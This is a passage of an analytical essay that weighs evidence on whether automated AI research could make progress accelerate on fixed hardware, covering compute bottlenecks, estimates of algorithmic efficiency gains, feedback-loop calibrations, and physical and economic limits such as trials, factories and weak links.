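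| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the estimates in the first column are less stable than this suggests. With different compute prices, the estimate falls below 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements. With data from 2020 onwards, it is less than one standard error above 1. The estimates in the second column stay near or below zero throughout, which at first makes them look more reliable.

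Part of that stability may come from Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute was one third of training compute for every firm in every year. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, the same $1 billion and $3 billion that Epoch AI regrouped. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two categories, and Epoch AI estimates a very different ratio, with nine times as much compute going to other R&D as to final runs.

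Using the wrong ratio of research compute to training compute would do no harm if the ratio never changed. But holding the ratio constant also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is supposed to vary in the second version. That version also controls for training compute, and therefore for research compute, which is always a third of training compute. Only headcount is left to vary, so the estimate depends on how hiring moved with prices and doesn't reflect changes in experimentation.

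The error could be large. If, for a given amount of training compute, the true ratio doubled each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the corrected estimate would be 0.90, close to the middle of Davidson's range, instead of −0.10. If the ratio fell instead, the corrected estimate would be below −0.10. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. The variants in the table change the sample or the prices but keep the same ratio, so they do not test it.

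The headcounts also include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources, and the model treats all researchers as equally skilled. The two estimates are best read as evidence that the answer depends on whether research needs experiments near the size of the largest run.

Even if it does, the limit could change, because the number of useful experiments in Whitfill and Wu's model also depends on how small a test can be and still predict the result at full size. If AI researchers learned to use tests a tenth as large, the same chips could run ten times as many, and the maximum pace would rise tenfold whatever the value of σ.

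### Experiments that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. In one, a laboratory would randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much each improves its software. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, compute would be less of a bottleneck than many forecasters assume. Ho and Whitfill would also test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

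A trial that changed only compute budgets, and only slightly, would measure the weight of compute but give almost no information about ρ. Estimating ρ requires large changes in labour as well. With 100 times the labour, fixed compute and equal weights, the function predicts a pace of 10 at ρ = 0, 6 at ρ = −0.2 and 4 at ρ = −0.4. A company could not hire 100 times as many people for one team, but it could give some teams 100 times as many agents as others. If those agents mostly added to the quantity of labour, the trial would still not show what smarter agents could do.

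Measuring the outcome would be harder. A laboratory could ask each team to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score, but a team with few chips may benefit from ideas that came out of another team's experiments. A trial of a few months would also be too short to show any slower reorganisation of the kind Davidson expects. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized run, which few companies can afford and none would want to repeat just to measure the effect.

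In August 2026, new security rules restricted OpenAI's work on Astra. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for most of that compute, as one would expect when chips are scarce. This was nearly a natural experiment, but OpenAI did not report how much the switch slowed progress, which would help to estimate ρ.

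The company also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that available compute had grown significantly too, so the record could be due to more chips as much as to better agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their spending on inference and their spending on experimental compute, the latter by research area and over time. Outsiders could use those figures in place of Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio to estimate σ again.

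## Whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware

Even with enough compute for their experiments, AI researchers can speed up progress on existing chips only while there are better algorithms to find. The easiest improvements usually come first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress keeps speeding up only if improvements add research capacity faster than the work gets harder. Forecasters judge whether this will happen mainly from past gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are hard to measure.

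### Estimates of the yearly gain

Most estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency lie between about 3-fold and 10-fold, with outliers on both sides. The table collects figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, by Tadepalli in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and by Eth and Davidson in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It converts halving times into yearly factors.

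| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining, only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.1× | not given |
| Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Training for image recognition, Epoch AI's analysis | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Running open-weight models on science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
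| All software behind language models | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| All software behind language models, 2026 estimate | 10× | not given |

Over four years, a software gain of 3× a year cuts the compute needed for a given capability 81-fold, and a gain of 10× a year cuts it 10,000-fold.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues' 2.7× estimate covers only pretraining, while the 3.5× and 10× estimates cover everything except hardware, including reinforcement learning. The evidence also comes from different years. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and estimates for later years rely on uncertain compute figures.

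The highest figures cover short periods or are based on prices. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training systems to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days, a rate that would amount to about 25,000× over a year. Eth and Davidson note that this analysis was rough. Tadepalli cites falls of 9× to 900× a year in the price of a fixed capability, but part of those falls came from better hardware and from small models trained to imitate large ones. By contrast, nearly half of the algorithm families in a broad survey of computer science had hardly improved over several decades.

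### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace past gains to particular innovations. They started from Ho and colleagues' total, a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small language models, each with one modern component removed, and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same prediction error.

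The components were activation functions (a step inside each layer), positional encodings (which tell the model the order of the words), normalisation, learning-rate schedules and methods of updating parameters. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they gave a 7.9× gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the innovations partly overlap. Published estimates for sparse models, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise the total to about 76×, which leaves a 290-fold gap.

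To explain the gap, the researchers trained models of several sizes. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. At a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower error, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, about 10^22 FLOP, gives the transformer an advantage of several hundredfold.

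| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of data and parameters (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All of these | 3,360× | 100% |

Growth in compute therefore looks like progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when compute grows 4.1× a year, the advantage of a modern sparse transformer over an LSTM grows about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. The same models' advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. At 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations of 2012–2023 might have raised efficiency by only about 20×.

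If software works this way, a halt in hardware growth would also slow software progress. Laboratories would lose the extra benefit that old inventions bring in larger training runs. They might also miss new inventions that look useless, or even harmful, in small tests.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures are extrapolated from them over several orders of magnitude of compute. Tadepalli cites a total of 6,930× from the same research, about twice the figure above, but the same 2.6× for changes that help at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. They cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, but cost much more to run.

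Josephson similarly distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute to show a benefit. His team tested several of these advances on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. He estimates from the literature that the gain from the largest scale-dependent advances is 10–50× or more.

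Small tests can mislead researchers about which methods will matter. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and saw little benefit. It became important once models grew. DeepSeek-V3 shows that better methods can still make up for a shortage of chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson finds that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale.

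He estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That estimate should be treated with caution, because nearly all the scale-dependent advances he found were the transformer and its derivatives. The transformer also accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' results, so the two studies are largely about one invention.

A laboratory that stopped adding chips today would still have enough hardware to test new designs at today's scale, where an invention as good as the transformer would show most of its advantage. The laboratory would lose only the gains that depend on further hardware growth. That loss could be large, but the evidence does not show that software progress would stop.

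### The feedback condition

A laboratory with fixed chips and a fixed human staff can still increase its research effort, because better AI can do more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this loop as a product. AI progress keeps accelerating on its own if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose a new method raises efficiency by 1%. The same chips can then train a more capable model, which adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra effort produces further gains in efficiency. Each round of gains is larger than the one before if those further gains exceed 1%, but the effect dies away if they are smaller.

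The return to research allows for ideas getting harder to find. It is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. When both have grown steadily, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort:

return to research = log(yearly efficiency factor) ÷ log(yearly effort factor)

A product below 1 can still speed up research a good deal. At 0.5, a 1% gain leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress is then twice as sensitive to human effort as it would be without AI, but it does not keep accelerating once other inputs stop growing.

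Even if the product is above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which initially uses half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating that process's compute use would only double overall efficiency. Some individual improvements are also limited. For example, code that runs at 50% of a chip's possible speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

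The acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become much better at optimising code and algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Narrow skill would be enough to keep the loop going, but it could affect the rest of the economy much less than broad improvement would.

### A calibration that depends on one input

Cunningham and colleagues use a return to research of 1. Following Ho and colleagues, they assume that efficiency tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, based on growth in laboratory staff and in the supply of chips. They do not account for the compute used to run AI researchers, which is growing fast and makes up an unknown share of spending.

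To estimate how much capability rises with efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) is associated with a rise of roughly 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase corresponds to about 15 points. They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by some factor raises the score as much as multiplying compute by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, because an algorithm's benefit may depend on scale.

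The remaining unknown, ε, is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point:

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, a response of about 9% per point, which makes the whole product 0.56. To meet the condition, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive over those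 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from a survey of the company's own staff about their work, not total research output. But the response may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the response over those points would have been 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

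The conclusion also depends heavily on the yearly efficiency gain. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of this gain and keeps everything else the same. These results were calculated with the paper's formula but do not appear in the paper.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
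| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

If the yearly gain is tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%, so the condition holds and the conclusion reverses. The threshold equals the observed value at a yearly gain of about 7×, which is well within the range of published estimates.

The reversal is uncertain for two reasons. First, at 6.5 points for each e-fold increase, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would by itself add 15 points a year. Claude's score rose 16 points in more than a year, so larger training runs would have contributed almost nothing. If efficiency really grew tenfold, each e-fold increase was probably worth fewer than 6.5 points. At 4 points, the threshold would be 12% and the condition would fail again. Second, recent efficiency gains should be compared with research effort over the same period, which coding agents have increased.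 If effort grew 5× a year instead of 3×, the threshold with a tenfold efficiency gain would be 11%.

The calibration is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Plausible inputs give either answer.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of capability combines. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

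Better efficiency works like population growth among AI researchers, because it lets a fixed number of chips do the work of more of them. But if efficiency is all that improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computation while the tasks that still need people hold up research. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them.

Each condition is a ratio, and both ratios have to exceed 1:

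efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

capability returns = growth of the limit set by human-only tasks ÷ growth of research input

Tadepalli measures growth in natural logarithms. He estimates efficiency growth at 0.92 a year, or about 2.5×, and growth in laboratory staff at 0.86, or about 2.4×. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of their growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work each longer horizon covers. In that data, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The remaining tasks limit research less as their share shrinks, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

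| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range that reflects the published evidence. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of them, but Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not its probability. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

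His figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open-weight models, which is closest to the quantity used in the model. The other half is split equally among Ho and colleagues' estimate, an estimate for image recognition, and the scale-independent part of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. These weights are a judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate raises efficiency returns to about 1.26, while using it alone lowers them to 0.1. A tenfold yearly gain would raise them to 2.7.

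A more basic limitation is that the model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out experimental and training compute, so neither a shortage of experiments nor the time and chips needed to train the next AI model can slow progress. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. In one variant, he counts experimental compute as a research input when he measures past growth. Research input then grew by 1.15 a year rather than 0.86, which would put efficiency returns at 0.8.

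Removing two other simplifications would make acceleration more likely. The model never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely a cheaper worker. But leaving out experiments seems to matter more for forecasts of the next few years, because laboratories already use several times as much compute for experiments and other development work as for final training runs. The 49% is best read as the result for a laboratory whose progress is never limited by experiments or training runs.

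### The case for acceleration after full automation

Eth and Davidson start at a later point, when AI can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a laboratory can use its training chips to run many copies. They estimate that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a frontier model in 2025, and expect it to reach many millions within a few years. Progress would speed up at once, and the remaining question is whether it would keep speeding up.

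In a simple example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes more papers, but there are now two AIs to write them.

| | Each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | Each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
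| Second | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

In the left-hand column, the work grows faster than the number of AIs, so progress slows. In the right-hand column, the work grows more slowly than the number of AIs, and the doublings come so quickly that the model reaches infinity after eight months, though real software would run into limits before then.

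The returns to software research, r, are the number of times that software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If researchers working in parallel don't get in each other's way, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 3, for example, each takes 63% as long.

Epoch AI estimated r for several fields from the growth in each field's efficiency and number of researchers. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson give most weight to the image recognition estimate, whose interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. For language models, Tadepalli cites an estimate of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

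These figures make acceleration plausible, but they come from periods when researchers also had more compute every year. If some of the gains depended on that compute, r would be lower on fixed hardware. On the other hand, most of the estimates cover only efficiency, while better software also gives AI new abilities. Eth and Davidson think these abilities matter more than efficiency, so they expect r to be above 1.

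They argue, as Davidson does, that fixed compute allows more experiments as better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. They argue that better algorithms also shorten the months it takes to train each new model. But training gets faster only if developers use the gains to shorten their runs instead of training more capable models for the same length of time.

Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly similar to the recent pace of progress from hardware and software together.

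### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this argument into a forecast. It gives a probability of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year after full automation, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means what hardware and software together have recently produced in a year. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one.

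The forecast assumes that AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 equally able ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant, nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks, and greater effective compute keeps improving capabilities as it has in the past. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. The simulations vary these inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
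|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Improvement left before software reaches its limits | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| Doublings in pace from doubling parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the initial speed-up is 8×, which is lower than most of the evidence behind it. Five researchers gave answers that imply about 10× when asked for a total and 28× when asked about separate sources of speed-up, and a simple economic model gave 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with how much a human brain computes while learning, then add guesses about how far a machine could surpass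 the brain.

Their value for r starts from image recognition and goes through several adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4.0 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
| No new hardware scales to develop algorithms for | 1.7 |
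| Fewer easy improvements left by 2030 | 1.2 |

Small changes to this chain would move r below 1. Without the two upward adjustments, r would be about 0.6 even before the last step. The adjustment for hardware scale assumes that 9/16 of past progress, or 56%, would have happened at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 20× at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360× along the growing compute frontier, which puts the fixed-scale share at only 37% on a logarithmic scale. Using 37% instead of 56% would put r near 0.8, though this comparison is rough because those experiments used tiny models.

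The 60% figure depends less on r than one might expect. If the initial speed-up stayed constant, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up above 6×, and fitting in ten years would require more than 20×. If each doubling in Forethought's range is equally likely, the chances of exceeding these thresholds are 60% and 17%, which almost match the published results of 57% and 18%. Feedback matters much more over shorter periods. Forethought finds a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, while a constant speed-up would give only 21%.

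The one-year forecast therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how much faster research would go immediately after full automation. Limits on experiments restrict that speed-up. With the substitution parameter of −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could raise the pace only 5.7-fold, just short of the sixfold increase that three years of progress requires.

AI is also likely to automate research gradually, so some of the acceleration would come before full automation and leave fewer easy improvements for later. Forethought tested a version with a gradual build-up and reached the same broad conclusion. If AI takes over all AI research, a forecast can reasonably include the possibility of a burst of several years' progress. Current evidence gives much weaker support for assuming the burst would keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

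## Physical experiments, factories and the wider economy

A burst of software progress would provide laboratories with AI researchers that think very quickly, but new drugs would still need trials, new chips would need factories, and companies would need time to change how they work. Some of these steps slow AI progress itself, while others only delay its wider effects.

### Faster thinking in a slow programme

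Suppose a research programme takes ten years, of which three go on thinking and seven on trials. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the thinking takes 0.3 years and the programme 7.3, a speed-up of only 1.37. In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ p)

Here s is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and p is how many times faster it makes that part. Even if thinking were instant, the speed-up would be only 1.43, so larger gains have to come from changing the trials. The table assumes seven one-year trials run one after another, and each row adds a change to the row above.

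| Change | Thinking | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.4 |
| Better predictions make three trials unnecessary | 0.3 years | 4 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 |
| The other four run in pairs | 0.3 years | 2 years | 2.3 years | 4.3 |
| A one-month simulation replaces the first pair | 0.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 7.2 |

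Researchers can run two trials at once only if neither design depends on the other's result. A simulation has to be accurate enough for people to act on, and checking its accuracy takes real experiments. If a ten-year project still needs one year-long trial, the total speed-up can't exceed ten.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research using the quantities in this example: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Here, raising AI's productivity from tenfold to infinity barely matters, while increasing its share of tasks matters a lot.

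A company could also run more programmes. If AI plans ten in the time one used to take, and someone pays for all the trials, the company finishes ten times as many, but the first results still take 7.3 years. Such slow steps delay the benefits of AI more than they reduce them.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei asks what would limit an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the value of extra intelligence in a task the marginal return to intelligence, and lists five factors that can keep it low.

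| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and AI would do only slightly better |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments |
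| Physical laws | The speed of light, or the minimum energy needed to erase a bit |

Amodei expects AI to run into these limits constantly at first, then gradually find ways around all of them except physical laws. For instance, AI might develop a test on cells that replaces an experiment on animals, or help to build a larger particle accelerator.

His boldest claim is that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at at least ten times the current rate. Such discoveries, like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come perhaps once a year and arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. As evidence that the rate could rise, he points out that the same few people often make several of them, and that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

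How much faster biology would get depends on the other half of its progress. If that half continued at its old pace and the two halves added together, progress would be 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needed both kinds of work, one after the other, it would be 1.8 times as fast. Amodei expects the rest of biology mostly to follow from the major discoveries, which would make the overall speedup closer to tenfold. But CRISPR was picked in hindsight, and several of his other examples are instruments, such as microscopes and gene sequencers, that people had to build and refine over many years.

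Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. Amodei replies that he means an AI that does the whole job, including directing laboratory robots and people. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues instead that Amodei gives the limits too much weight, since nobody can be confident that there is no way to ease or avoid them. That is true, but how long the workarounds would take to develop remains open, and a forecast to 2030 depends on whether it is two years or ten.

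### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software chooses the next ones. Suppose that a round of tests on cells takes ten days: five for the cells to grow, one to handle them and four to analyse the results and plan the next round. If robots and AI cut the handling, analysis and planning to half a day in total, a round takes 5.5 days, and the laboratory can complete 66 rounds a year instead of 36.

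If the robots also handle 100 times as many samples per round, the laboratory tests about 180 times as many samples a year, but researchers can use the results of one round to plan the next only 1.8 times as often. Automation therefore helps most with screening, where researchers test thousands of candidates independently, and least where each experiment depends on the last.

Amodei's examples of AI breakthroughs in biology are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs new ones. AlphaFold makes some experiments unnecessary because researchers can use a predicted shape instead of determining it in the laboratory. Removing experiments is the most valuable kind of change in the ten-year example, but AlphaFold's success doesn't show how much faster a whole drug programme becomes.

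AI has made more progress where experiments need only a computer and nothing has to be grown or built between experiments, as in GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own draft model. Extrapolating from this to biology or materials would be a mistake. A sensible assumption for those fields is that the number of samples tested will increase greatly and the number of rounds much less.

### Adoption outside the laboratory

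Once a system works, people have to find uses for it and adapt their work to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long chain of causes separates better AI from its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

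Narayanan, in a presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the chain into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then try the products, perhaps to make simple apps, and finally people adapt what they do to the new possibilities. He stresses the gap between models and products, arguing that one can't tell from tests of a model whether the products built on it are useful.

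In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, since a much faster phase could follow a slow start, but it isn't evidence that one will.

For forecasts of capability, a more damaging objection is that AI companies can adopt their own products without waiting for anyone else, as OpenAI's researchers have done with agents. This is the easiest case for adoption, because the users are experts and there are few outsiders to persuade, but it is also the case that matters for AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for jobs and economic growth, but it applies to AI capability mainly through revenue, because slow adoption leaves less money for compute.

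### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects AI's economic effects to come slowly because he sees production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). The classic example, retold in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, leaked in cold weather.

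American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. People are not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate, even though the computer does the arithmetic almost instantly.

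As with researchers and compute, an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. When tasks that make up a share s of the economy become unlimited and everything else stays the same:

output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, describes two of Jones's cases. One is software, which is about 2% of the American economy. The other is cognitive labour, which is about half of the economy's inputs. Replacing all of that labour would raise output by 19% in one of Jones's illustrative calculations. The table applies the formula to both shares.

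| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1,500% |

The gain from software is small in every row, so that part of the argument is robust. The gain from cognitive labour depends almost entirely on σ, and the 19% figure comes from a low value of 0.2. In the formula, displaced workers also stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would more than double even at σ = 0.2. That assumption is too optimistic, but some of them would surely move.

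Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, add automation over time. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. They also estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. This estimate relies on an unusual source, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

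Jones and Tonetti simulate the future, with automation speeding up the discovery of new ideas and new ideas speeding up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They warn that the draft's numbers may change. For the next decade, they cite other economists' estimates that AI will add from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or at most about 7% over ten years.

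*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies for the optimists that weak links stop mattering once general-purpose robots can replace human labour. The blog's author expects this to happen early enough for economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by then.

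Despite the gap between these numbers, the two sides disagree mainly about timing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links. Past automation is a poor guide to the timing, because most earlier machines did a narrow set of tasks, while a robot that could do any physical job would remove many weak links at once. That would still require building hundreds of millions of such robots.

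### Which limits slow AI itself

Clinical trials can delay a cancer drug for years without delaying the next AI model. The table groups the main limits by where they apply.

| Limit | Effect on AI capability | Effect on the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials and medical rules | Almost none | Later treatments |
| Slow adoption by companies | Less revenue to pay for compute | Later gains in productivity |
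| Chip research | Slower improvement in hardware | Dearer computing |
| New factories and power stations | Fewer chips and less power to run them | Slower growth in goods of all kinds |
| Lack of capable robots | Slower construction and less physical data | Physical work still needs people |

AI can improve a chip's design on a computer, but testing a new manufacturing process means sending wafers through a factory. If each test takes three months, researchers can run only four successive tests a year, however clever they are, though they can try many variations in each one, as in an automated laboratory. Jones's slides from February 2026 name ASML's lithography machines as a weak link, and a better algorithm doesn't make those faster to build.

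These steps differ greatly in how long they take. A laboratory can use a better algorithm within days or weeks, whereas new chip designs and memory plants take a year or more. If AI software made several years' progress in one year, most of that year would pass before the supply of chips responded. In the meantime, better software could make existing factories more productive, for instance by raising yields.

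### How feedback loops add up

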